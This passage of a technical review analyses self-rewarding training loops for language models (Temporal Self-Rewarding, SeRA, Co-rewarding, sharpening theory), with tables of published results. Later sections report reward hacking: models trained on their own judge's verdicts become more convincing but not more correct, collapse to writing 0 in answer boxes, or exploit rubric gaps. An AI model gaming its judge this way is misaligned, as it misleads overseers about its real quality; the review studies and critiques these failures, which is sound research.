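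4. A copy of the current model trains on these pairs with DPO. The result is a temporary "future" model.
5. The future model writes seven answers, and the current model scores them. If the best one scores higher than the chosen answer, it replaces it. The rejected answer stays the same.
6. The current model trains on the updated pairs and goes on to the next round. The future model is no longer needed.

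Suppose that in round 2 the current model scores its own seven answers 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the SFT model's answers 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1. The plain loop would pair a 4 with a 3 from the current model's answers. Phase one instead pairs a 4 with the 1 from the SFT model. The future model's answers then score 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3, so the 5 replaces the 4 as the chosen answer. The final pair has a gap of four points instead of one. This method would have kept the prompt even if all seven of the current model's answers had scored 4, a tie that would have made the plain loop drop it.

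In round 1, the SFT model and the current model are the same, so the anchor only changes the rejected answer from the worst of seven to the worst of 14.

### The judge can still drift

The SFT model that writes the old answers is fixed, but their scores can change during training because the current model assigns them. If the current model has come to favor padding, it may give a short, correct answer from the SFT model a 1 and a padded answer from the future model a 5. Training on that pair could teach padding more strongly than the plain loop would, because the plain loop compares the current model's own answers, which would all be padded to a similar degree. The method doesn't check the judge against an earlier checkpoint, a second judge or a slowly updated teacher.

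Pairs with a wider quality gap probably reduce labelling errors indirectly, since a judge is less likely to misorder two answers of very different quality. The gap was also wider under the new method when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, so the difference doesn't appear only in the judgments of the model being trained. But Wang and colleagues don't report how accurate the judge was in any round.

Training can also amplify a consistent difference between old and new answers far beyond its original size. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started with a Llama-3.2-3B model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. After they trained it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it averaged 81.1.

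The same paper shows that a weaker model's answers can serve as rejected examples without any judge. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers over those of a 3B model from the same family, which raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. These labels depend only on which model wrote each answer, so changes in a judge cannot affect them, but they are wrong whenever the weaker model answers better.

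*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes T-SPIN, which similarly ranks answers by which model wrote them. It ranks a reference answer from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated by ChatGPT, above the current model's answer, and the current model's answer above the initial model's. The second comparison still provides a training signal once the current model's answers resemble the reference answers. After five rounds, Zephyr-7B averaged 43.47% on ten benchmarks with the second comparison and 41.79% without it. This supports keeping old answers as rejected examples, but T-SPIN also relies on reference answers from outside the loop (50,000 in this test), which a self-rewarding loop is meant to do without.

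### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 instruction examples and 1,871 judging examples. They compared two rounds of the full method with four rounds of the plain loop, because each round of the full method trains with DPO twice. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 in percent, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Method | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
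|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 5.96 | 10.99 | 15.71 | 17.08 | 19.69 |
| Old rejected answers only | 5.96 | 11.61 | 19.69 | 27.20 | 29.06 |
| Full method | 5.96 | 19.07 | 29.44 | – | – |

The full method scored 9.75 points higher than the plain loop, far more than chance would explain on 805 prompts. Its answers were longer (2,063 characters against 1,882), but it still led by 8 points after correction for length (27.94% against 19.92%).

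The full method and the plain loop use the same amount of compute for DPO training, but not for generating and scoring answers. The full method generated about 210,000 answers over two rounds. If the plain loop also generated seven answers per prompt, it produced 140,000 over four rounds.

Using old answers as rejected examples had almost no effect in round 1, when the "old" model was also the current one. The gain over the plain loop then grew to 4 points in round 2 and 10 in round 3 as the two models diverged, as expected if the contrast between them is what helps. Rejected answers matter in this setup. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on its highest-scoring answers, it finished four rounds at 5.59%, below where it started.

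Yet the plain loop gained more in round 4 than in round 3, although the chosen and rejected answers had grown much more alike by then. The weakening signal seems to have slowed learning without stopping it.

For the same amount of DPO training, the future model hardly changes the win rate, though the full method uses half as many prompts. Old answers alone reach 19.69% after two DPO runs and 29.06% after four, compared with 19.07% and 29.44% for the full method. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives a reason to expect more from the future model, because DPO has no direct signal to make high-quality answers more likely if the dataset contains none.

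The future model looks slightly better on length-controlled scores. After four DPO runs, the full method scores 27.94%, against 25.73% for old answers alone. After two runs, old answers alone score 20.96%, while the full method scores 20.48% in the main results and 24.08% in the ablation table. The 20.48% figure appears in two further tables, so 24.08% is probably the mistake, which would put old answers alone slightly ahead at that stage.

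The benefits extended modestly to tasks outside the training prompts. Accuracy on GSM8K was 53.0% after SFT, 55.0% after the plain loop and 56.3% after the full method. In the ICML 2026 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues add that the strategy also helped in online reinforcement learning on mathematics.

### Other models and outside judges

The next table compares the final rounds of both methods on five models, again in percent.

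| Model | Plain loop, win rate | Full method, win rate | Plain loop, length-controlled | Full method, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.42 | 8.20 | 3.37 | 3.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.69 | 29.44 | 19.92 | 27.94 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.91 | 33.66 | 35.57 | 38.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.14 | 35.90 | 21.53 | 34.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.58 | 35.16 | 25.48 | 30.58 |

The method roughly doubled Qwen's win rate, but on the 3B model the gain disappears after correcting for length. Wang and colleagues say their method amplifies whatever improvement self-rewarding already produces, and self-rewarding produced almost none at this size.

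At 70B, the lead in win rate is only 0.75 points, which could easily be chance, though the length-controlled lead is about 3 points. The plain loop was still improving at that size, from 29.88% to 32.91% in its last round. The 70B model's original answers may also have been good enough that they added less contrast as rejected examples.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the model's own judging with AutoJ, a separately trained judge whose weights stay fixed. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B after the final round.

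| Judge | Plain loop, win rate | Full method, win rate | Plain loop, length-controlled | Full method, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 19.69 | 29.44 | 19.92 | 27.94 |
| AutoJ-6B | 22.36 | 28.57 | 20.95 | 22.30 |
| AutoJ-13B | 28.94 | 35.40 | 19.59 | 19.87 |

Using old answers as rejected examples raised the win rate even with a judge that couldn't drift, so the method must do something besides correcting the judge's drift. A better judge helped about as much, since the plain loop with AutoJ-13B as judge nearly matched the full method when the model judged its own answers.

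The length-controlled scores are less encouraging. With AutoJ-13B as the judge, the full method's score fell from 26.61% after round 1 to 19.87% after round 2, while its uncorrected win rate rose from 31.30% to 35.40%. Most likely, the judge favored longer answers and pairing old answers with new ones made this bias easier to learn. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method wins whichever judge it uses, but they base this on the uncorrected win rate and on Arena-Hard, another benchmark that compares answers in pairs.

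### Wider pairs or softer labels

CREAM and Temporal Self-Rewarding both treat close pairs as poor training data. CREAM smooths the labels, which weakens the training signal further. Temporal Self-Rewarding instead looks for a pair with a clearer difference and trains on it as if the label were certain.

Other research doesn't settle how wide the difference should be. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes a literature split between favoring strong contrasts and favoring fine distinctions. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) generated 200 answers per prompt and scored them with a separate reward model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.18% when the chosen answer scored two standard deviations above the prompt's average and the rejected one two below. When the rejected answer scored one standard deviation above average,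 the win rate was 34.63%. But pairing the best answer with the worst did about 3 points worse than the moderately wide pairs, possibly because such pairs are too easy and the model overfits them. An anchor that produces wider pairs as the model improves could eventually cause the same problem.

One could combine the two approaches by building wide pairs first and then softening or dropping those that two judges disagree on. Wang and colleagues say that Temporal Self-Rewarding is compatible in theory with methods that improve the judge, but they didn't test a combination.

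Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, come close to it with a separate reward model. They rate each pair by

|difference in reward-model scores| − |difference in implicit rewards|

This rating favors pairs that the reward model separates widely and the language model does not yet. It is also low when both separate the answers strongly but in opposite directions. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the right one, while the implicit reward scored the right one 5.5 higher. The pair's rating was 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. Without the absolute values, the rating would have been 11.7, and the mislabelled pair would have counted as excellent training data.

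Combining old answers with CREAM's scoring would be harder. CREAM scores answers by their implicit reward, which depends on a reference model. If the reference model also generated the old answers, their average implicit reward is at most zero, while the average for the current model's answers is at least zero, whatever their quality. (Both averages are Kullback-Leibler divergences, the first with a minus sign.) Successive checkpoints would therefore tend to rank the old answers lower, and the consistency rate would rise without the labels becoming more reliable. A prompted judge would avoid this problem, though it could still learn to prefer the newer style.

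## How SeRA and Co-rewarding draw rewards from past checkpoints

In SeRA and Co-rewarding, older versions of the model help determine the reward. By contrast, CREAM uses the previous checkpoint only to decide how certain its labels should be, and Temporal Self-Rewarding uses the SFT model only to write rejected answers. SeRA (self-reviewing and alignment) scores answers by mixing the implicit rewards from the last two rounds, and trains with DPO on preference pairs. Co-rewarding takes its labels from a copy of the model whose weights are a running average of past weights. It trains with reinforcement learning on math problems rather than on preference pairs, and each label is a final answer.

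### Selecting pairs by their reward gap

*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) starts from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with answers rated by GPT-4. Much of the training data therefore has labels from an outside judge, and only part of each round is self-rewarding. Round 1 is ordinary DPO on all the labelled pairs.

1. For every labelled pair, the program computes the margin s(chosen) − s(rejected), where s is the implicit reward. It keeps the 70% of pairs with the largest margins.
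2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt. The one with the highest implicit reward becomes "chosen" and the one with the lowest becomes "rejected".
3. The program keeps the self-made pairs with the largest margins, enough to replace the 30% it dropped in step 1.
4. The model trains with DPO on both sets.

If the implicit reward contradicts GPT-4's label, the margin is negative and the pair is among the first SeRA discards. For a pair the model generated itself, the implicit reward determines both the label and the margin, so the margin is never negative, and a large one shows only that the model is confident.

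Selection works well when the label errors are random. Ko and colleagues swapped the labels on 40% of the UltraFeedback pairs and trained TinyLlama-1.1B on them. With Claude 3 as the judge, SeRA's win rate against the SFT model was 68.3%, compared with 53.6% for plain DPO, 52.6% for conservative DPO and 61.0% for the corrected loss from *Provably Robust DPO*. A bias that the model shares with the labels is harder to filter out, because it produces large margins. Selection did weaken one such bias, related to answer length. On the original labels, length explained 13% of the variation in the chosen answers' implicit rewards after training on every pair, and 8% after training on the selected ones.

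### Mixing the rewards from two rounds

SeRA's implicit reward measures how much one round of training changed an answer's log-probability. From round 3 on, the score combines the last two rounds. Let π₀ be the SFT model, and π₁ and π₂ the models after rounds 1 and 2. The score in round 3 is

r(y) = (1 − γ) × [log π₂(y) − log π₁(y)] + γ × [log π₁(y) − log π₀(y)]

with γ = 0.3. Suppose round 1 raised answer A's log-probability by 6 and answer B's by 2, while round 2 raised A's by 1 and B's by 3. Round 2 alone puts B ahead by 2 points. The mixed scores are 2.5 for A and 2.7 for B, so B's lead shrinks to 0.2 and the pair will probably miss the cut. With γ at 0.5, A would win by 3.5 to 2.5. At that setting log π₁ cancels out, and the score ranks answers by their total change since SFT. Averaging the two rounds equally is therefore the same as measuring the implicit reward against an older reference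 model.

The score uses at most the two previous rounds. In round 4, it uses rounds 2 and 3 but not round 1, the only round trained entirely on GPT-4's labels.

The evidence for mixing is thin. Ko and colleagues tried values of γ from 0 to 0.9 on TinyLlama and found that 0.1 to 0.5 worked better than 0.7 or 0.9, but the win rates in their plot span only about 2.5 points. The main experiments also stop after round 3, so the mixed score affects only one round. Even in that round it changes little, since about 97% of the pairs selected with γ = 0.3 are also selected with γ = 0. The two sets have a Jaccard similarity (shared pairs divided by all pairs in either set) of 0.94.

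### What SeRA gained

The table shows percentage win rates against each model's SFT version on UltraFeedback test prompts, with Claude 3 as the judge. Iterative DPO trains for several rounds and updates the reference model after each one. The results in the last column use the same labelled pairs plus almost seven times as many self-made ones.

| Model | DPO | Iterative DPO | SeRA | SeRA, more self-made pairs |
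|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 59.8 | 64.4 | 73.1 | 79.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 57.5 | 65.9 | 71.7 | 76.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.6 | 81.8 | 84.4 | 90.6 |

SeRA's lead over iterative DPO is smallest on Mistral-7B, and on AlpacaEval prompts SeRA scores lower (86.9% against 89.0%). The results in the last column also reflect more training, since those models were trained on 2.7 times as many pairs in each later round.

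TinyLlama kept improving slowly in longer runs, from 70.2% after round 2 to 73.1%, 74.5% and 74.8% after rounds 3 to 5. CREAM's plain loop had collapsed by round 5, but SeRA took 70% of its pairs in every round from data labeled by GPT-4. Those labels probably did more for stability than the mixed score. Training only on self-made pairs did worse than training on a mixture. Performance dipped slightly when Ko and colleagues raised the number of self-made pairs to three times the size of the original dataset, which they suggest may be due to model bias or repetitive answers.

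SeRA also compares the implicit reward with a prompted judge. TinyLlama couldn't produce usable scores from the original loop's prompt, and Mistral-7B once gave a score of 10 on the five-point scale. The pairs chosen by Mistral's implicit reward were 74% similar to Claude 3's choices, compared with 62% for those chosen by its prompted scores. This supports CREAM's decision to avoid prompted judging with small models.

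### A slow copy that supplies the answers

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests three variants of TTRL's majority-vote labeling. The first has the model answer both the original and a reworded version of each problem, and uses the majority answer to each version as the label for the other. The second, Co-rewarding-II, takes its labels from a slowly updated copy of the model. The third combines the two.

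1. The current model writes eight solutions to each problem.
2. The slow copy writes eight solutions of its own.
3. The slow copy's most common final answer becomes the label.
4. Each of the current model's solutions earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
5. The current model trains on these rewards with GRPO.
6. The slow copy moves a little towards the current model:

θ_slow ← α × θ_slow + (1 − α) × θ_current

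θ stands for a model's weights, and α is the retention, the share of the slow copy kept at each step. Tarvainen and Valpola's teacher uses the same update. GRPO usually keeps a reference model in memory anyway, to limit how far the current model moves from it, and the slow copy also serves as that reference.

### How far the slow copy lags

A model's share of the average starts at 1 − α and is multiplied by α at every later step. With α = 0.99, it halves in ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69 steps. The table also shows how much of a sudden, lasting change in the current model's weights reaches the slow copy.

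| Retention per step | Half-life in steps | Absorbed after 10 steps | Absorbed after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 65% | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10% | 63% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 0.1% | 1% |

If the current model suddenly starts giving 0 as its final answer to most problems, plain majority voting immediately makes 0 the label, and training reinforces it. If the slow copy's behavior shifts roughly in proportion to its weights, then with α = 0.99 it gives 0 on fewer than 10% of attempts after 10 steps. Its majority answers stay sensible, so answers of 0 get no reward and training corrects the current model. If the error lasted 69 steps, the slow copy's behavior would have moved halfway to the current model's, and its majority answers could start changing to 0.

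Real improvement is delayed in the same way. If the current model learns to solve a kind of problem that the slow copy still gets wrong, the wrong answer remains the label, and GRPO makes the new, correct solutions less likely. When the current model improves at a steady pace, the slow copy eventually trails it by α/(1 − α) steps, or 99 steps at α = 0.99. Higher retention gives more protection but a longer delay, because averaging slows good and bad changes equally.

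Zhang and colleagues raise the retention from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so the slow copy learns quickly at first and ends up almost frozen. (The formula they print would end at exactly 1, but this hardly matters.) After 300 steps, about the length of their run on their largest dataset, the starting model would make up about 22% of the slow copy, the first 100 steps 33%, the next 100 steps 36%, and the last 100 steps only 9%. An error that appeared late in training would hardly affect the labels before the run ended. Stable training for 300 steps is therefore weak evidence that the method would stay stable for several thousand.

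### Training with and without the slow copy

Zhang and colleagues trained models on two problem sets, MATH (7,500 questions) and DAPO-14k (about 14,100), and tracked accuracy on 5,000 held-out MATH questions. With plain majority voting and no slow copy, accuracy rose and then collapsed in several runs on both sets. The reworded-question variant stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k. Co-rewarding-II, which uses the slow copy, stayed stable throughout.

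Label accuracy followed a similar course. On DAPO-14k, the labels from plain majority voting improved briefly and then fell to nearly 0% correct. When the researchers froze the copy at its starting weights, label accuracy stayed flat, at around 25% for Qwen3-4B. With the slowly updated copy, it rose steadily. Using a separate model was therefore enough to keep the labels from collapsing, but they improved only if that model was also updated.

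After the collapse, the model could still reason but had learned a trick for the answer box. In one example, it works through a fraction correctly, arrives at 142, and then writes 0 in the box. Qwen3-4B's score on MATH500, a 500-question test, fell from 73.4% before the collapse to 2.8% after it, while its score on CRUX, a coding test, barely changed (53.0% to 52.75%).

The next table shows average accuracy over four math benchmarks: MATH500, GSM8K, and the AMC and AIME24 competition problems. The last column gives results for training on the correct answers.

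| Model and training set | Plain majority vote | Frozen copy | Slow copy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 58.6 | 58.5 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO-14k | 57.9 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 38.8 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 39.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DAPO-14k | 35.0 | 36.9 | 39.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, DAPO-14k | 46.9 | – | 58.1 | 60.6 |

Updating the copy added 1.3 to 2.8 points over freezing it. Two of the benchmarks are very small (AMC has 83 questions) and the results have no error bars, but updating scored higher in all four comparisons. For Qwen3-4B, the majority-vote score comes from before the collapse, so the gap at the end of training was far larger than 11 points.

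On DAPO-14k, training with correct answers still worked better than with the slow copy's labels, except on GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B reached 94.0% with the slow copy and 87.2% with correct answers. Plain majority voting reached 91.7%, so most of that advantage can't come from the slow copy.

Co-rewarding-II did worse than plain majority voting on some benchmarks. Training Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with Co-rewarding-II lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 44.76% to 37.45%, while majority voting lowered it to 43.35%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the model scored 8.25% after Co-rewarding-II and 15.45% after majority voting.

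### Later tests of the same idea

*M-GRPO* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets the current model and the slow copy vote together, with the slow copy casting a quarter of the votes. On Qwen3-4B, SRT, a plain majority-vote method, peaked at 79.2% on MATH500 and ended at 47.5%. M-GRPO, which also discards unusually confident solutions, ended at 79.75%. A minority of votes from the slow copy may therefore be enough to prevent collapse, though the current model could outvote it. Drawing more solutions per problem only delayed SRT's collapse.

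Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, use the slow copy as one of three sources of labels. Their own method addresses a different kind of instability by averaging each solution's reward over many sets of voting solutions. They held one correct solution fixed, drew 100 sets of 15 other solutions to vote with it, and found that it could earn a reward in one set but not in another. A slow copy that votes with only eight solutions has the same sampling noise, however stable its weights are.

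Whether the copy should be updated at all seems to depend on the task. *Watching Itself Watch* (2026), on video reasoning, argues that a fixed teacher limits performance to the starting model's ability and that a moving-average teacher lifts this limit. But its teacher also sees the correct answer, which protects it from drifting. *Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* (2026) reports the opposite result for detecting objects in images without labels. A teacher updated at every step scored 44.0%, one updated every half epoch scored 45.8%, and a frozen one scored 46.2%.

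The slow copy also starts out identical to the model it teaches, so the two begin with the same most common answer to each problem. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that, for problems with two possible answers, majority voting reinforces whichever answer the model already gives most often. It instead takes each model's labels from a separate peer, so the direction of learning depends on whether the peer's majority answer is right. By the same reasoning, a slow copy whose majority answer is wrong at the start pushes the current model toward that wrong answer, and the copy then follows the model.

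That argument considers each problem separately, but training combines many problems in one update. Wilson and colleagues looked at 76 problems on which Qwen3-4B's majority answer was wrong. An update based on majority labels for the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the other problems in the batch outweighed the wrong label. But if the model writes 0 in every answer box, it makes the same error on each problem, so the rest of the batch would not correct it.

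## When successive judges agree and are wrong

A self-rewarding loop can settle into stable, consistent judgments that are wrong. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which makes the main theoretical case for such loops, proves that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model. The proof guarantees that the model becomes confident in the answers it favors most, whether or not they are correct.

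### What the theorems guarantee

In this version of the loop, an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model. No model is prompted to judge the answers, and unlike the implicit reward, this reward doesn't subtract the reference model's log-probability. Each round, the current model writes n pairs of answers, and a DPO-style loss fits the next model to the difference in reward within each pair.

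Fu and colleagues summarize a model's confidence in its policy condition number,

κ = average over prompts of 1 / π(y*|x)

where y* is the model's single most probable answer. If the top answers to two prompts have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, κ is (2 + 10)/2 = 6. Complete certainty gives 1, and a model that spreads its probability over many answers has a large κ.

The first theorem covers a single round. An update fails on a prompt if the new model gives its own top answer a probability of one half or less. (Above one half, picking the likeliest next word at every step is sure to produce that answer.) In the hardest cases, the failure rate is at least about

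√(κ₀ × log|Π| / n)

where κ₀ belongs to the starting model and |Π| is the number of models that training could produce. Leaving out log|Π|, a κ₀ of 16 and 10,000 pairs give a failure rate of 4%, while a κ₀ of 2,500 gives 50%.

The second theorem covers T rounds. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

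[1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)] / (γδ√n)

Here c is the minimum confidence, the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round. The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The starting model appears only in the second term, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With n = 10,000, κ₀ = 16, c = 0.04, and γ and δ both 0.5, the numbers are:

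| Rounds | First term | Starting model's term | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 36% |
| 2 | 5.00 | 0.87 | 23% |
| 3 | 5.00 | 0.19 | 21% |
| 4 | 5.00 | 0.04 | 20% |

The starting model's influence fades quickly, but the second term of the bound, which carries that influence, is never larger than the first. Because c is defined over every round, including the start, 1/π(y*|x) cannot exceed 1/c on any prompt, and neither can its average, κ₀. Removing the second term can therefore at most halve the bound. For the same reason, Fu and colleagues' formula for the number of rounds needed, log(cκ₀)/log(1 + √(nc)), always gives zero or less. Defining c over the later rounds only would avoid this, but the theorem would then assume that the later models are confident, which is much of what it is meant to prove.

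The theorem also assumes that c and γ stay above zero. Fu and colleagues call both assumptions standard and point out that exact ties are rare. But near-ties are common, and Wang and colleagues designed CREAM for those cases. If the top answer to just one prompt is 1% more likely than the runner-up, γ is 0.01 and the bound is 50 times as large as in the example. Long answers can also make c very small. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. With c that low and 10,000 pairs, the bound will usually exceed 100% and so rule nothing out.

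### Growing certain of a wrong answer

These results, like CREAM's convergence theorem, would hold even if all of the model's preferred answers were wrong. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference".

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that when the reward is log-probability, the best new model raises each of the old probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales them, where β has the same role as in DPO. As a small example, suppose β is 1, so that each round squares the probabilities before rescaling, and the model initially gives a wrong answer the highest probability.

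| After round | Favorite answer (wrong) | Correct answer | Another wrong answer | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% | 1.16 |
| 3 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.02 |

The condition number improves every round, even as the model almost stops giving the correct answer. The order of the three answers never changes. Ranking them by implicit reward, measured from the starting model, also gives the same order after every round, so successive checkpoints would have a consistency rate of 1.

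The theorem's own settings would make this happen faster. It calls for a β of about 1/√n or less, which for 10,000 pairs means raising the probabilities to a power of about 101 in a single round. (Fu and colleagues' objective and loss use β in opposite senses, and the proof fits the sense used here.)

Whether this sharpening helps depends on how well probability tracks correctness. Tomihari and Sato prove that, as sharpening increases, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true reward and the log-probability. For right-or-wrong answers, accuracy rises only if correct answers have a higher average log-probability than the model's answers overall. In the example, the correct answer starts with a log-probability of −1.20 and the average is −1.03, so accuracy falls.

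On real mathematics problems, the answers a model considers more likely are often more accurate. Tomihari and Sato sampled from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its answer probabilities raised approximately to the fourth power, and accuracy on MATH500 rose from 50.8% to 71.4%. Doing the same to a model with random weights also raised the average log-probability of its answers, but its accuracy stayed at zero. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) introduced this account of self-improvement as sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, and they state that sharpening cannot create information the model lacks. They assume that a model's own reward is linked to the quality of its answers, and they support this assumption with earlier successes and with tests showing that correct answers tend to be likelier.

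Fu and colleagues' bound improves as the number of samples grows, but larger training sets are not necessarily safer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that, in reinforcement learning on problems without answer labels, the same algorithm that is safe with few problems collapses with many, although models that start out confident never collapse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that training succeeds at first and then collapses, and that small datasets prevent the collapse. These findings do not contradict the bound, because a collapsed model can be very confident. For example, if only the final answer counts, a model that writes 0 in every answer box has a condition number of 1.

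### Training a model to persuade its judge

The theorems do not cover prompted judges. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* tests the effect of training a model on a prompted judge's verdicts, using grade-school math problems from GSM8K and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct result. A score of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance.
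3. An accepted answer becomes "chosen" and a rejected one "rejected".
4. The model trains on these pairs with DPO, and the cycle repeats.

A separate program compares each final answer with the correct one, but its results are never used in training. The model must also answer in a short format that suppresses its reasoning. This keeps accuracy low by design and leaves many wrong answers for the judge to catch.

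On the full test set of 1,319 questions, self-play raised Qwen3-4B's acceptance rate from 71.6% to 93.8%, while its accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In a control run that based the reward on correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the acceptance rate did not inflate, so the inflation came from the judge's reward, not from DPO itself.

The paper describes one model in both roles but does not specify whether the updated weights did the judging in the second cycle. This matters less because a further test kept the original judge fixed and had it score wrong answers from before and after training. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 65% to 89% for the 4B model and from 44% to 93% for the 8B model. Since the judge was fixed, the rise came entirely from changes in the answers. The wrong answers it accepted after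 training were shorter on average than those it accepted before, so a correction for length would not have caught them.

Judges that played no part in training also accepted more of the 4B model's wrong answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
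| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% | 55% |

After training, the last three judges unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers, compared with about 47% if their mistakes had been independent. Using their joint verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%, and the share that a Qwen3-14B judge outside the group accepted from 56% to 85%.

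The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the model's error rate, so a more accurate model leaves less room for inflation. When the 4B model could reason at length, its accuracy was 84% and the gap after self-play was about 9 points, compared with 74 points in the short format. The inflation also does not always occur. With Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, it appeared in three of five runs.

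### Would an earlier checkpoint notice?

Checking the current judge against an earlier one would probably miss these errors. This is an inference, because the study did not measure how often successive judges agreed. Its fixed judge, the earliest checkpoint available, accepted 89% of the wrong answers. If the updated judge accepted as many, the two judges would agree on accepting at least 78% of the wrong answers. A consistency method that relies on disagreement to detect bad labels would not detect these.

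SCIR found that verdicts shared by its two judges were more accurate than either judge's alone, but it measured this on pairs from outside the loop. In the self-play study, the answers came from a model trained on which answers the judge accepted. Agreement can be informative on ordinary answers but much less so on answers from a model trained this way.

Softer labels might still slow the process, so a method like CREAM could help even if it detected no errors. The study didn't test such a method.

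Open-ended tasks add another kind of shared error, because successive judges usually work from the same instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that judges given a list of criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while strong judges without the list preferred the untrained model's. The trained model gained mostly on criteria that reward including something, such as completeness. Better checking of each criterion did not solve this, because the list left out important ways an answer can be bad. Two checkpoints judging from the same list would both lack criteria for those flaws.

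### Making the judge answer first

In the self-play study, the same 4B model rejected nearly all the bad answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one shown. Its false-positive rate was 0.012, compared with 0.719 when it was told to solve the problem itself and to reject when uncertain. The model could see the answer it was judging in both cases.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* attributes the difference to anchoring, in which seeing an answer pulls the judge's own calculation towards it. But the acceptance rule also changed. The first judge gave a score, while the second could accept only answers that matched its own. Part of the improvement may come from this change.

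The judge also has to solve the problems accurately itself. If it works independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate. Here the judge solved about 93% of the problems because it could reason at length, while the short format limited the model's submitted answers to about 20% accuracy. In an ordinary loop, the model would reason fully in both roles, so the judge's solution would be much like another sample from the writer, with many of the same errors. Comparing the two would then be close to majority voting.

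Results on programming tasks confirm that the judge's ability matters. A 1.7B model wrote 16 programs for each problem and a judge picked one. When a Qwen3-8B judge first committed to its own solution, the gap between how often it accepted its picks and how often those picks passed the tests fell from 38 to 23 points. The same step widened the gap from 59 to 64 points when the 1.7B model was the judge.

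For the training reward, the study had the judge solve each problem without seeing the model's answer, and the program accepted the answer only if it matched the judge's. Over two cycles and three runs, the program accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The reward no longer taught the model to persuade the judge, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed essentially flat. The method also needs final answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays, advice and most of the requests that self-rewarding loops were designed for.

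### Re-scoring a fixed set of answers

A fixed set of human-labeled answers gives the loop an external standard. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses such a set to monitor finished products, where a falling score may mean that the product got worse or that the judge changed. The current judge regularly re-scores items from the set. Because the items and their labels never change, only a change in the judge can move the average gap between its scores and the human ones.

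Li tests for such a change with a running series of bets. The stake starts at 1, and each re-scored item multiplies it by

1 + λ × (current gap − original gap)

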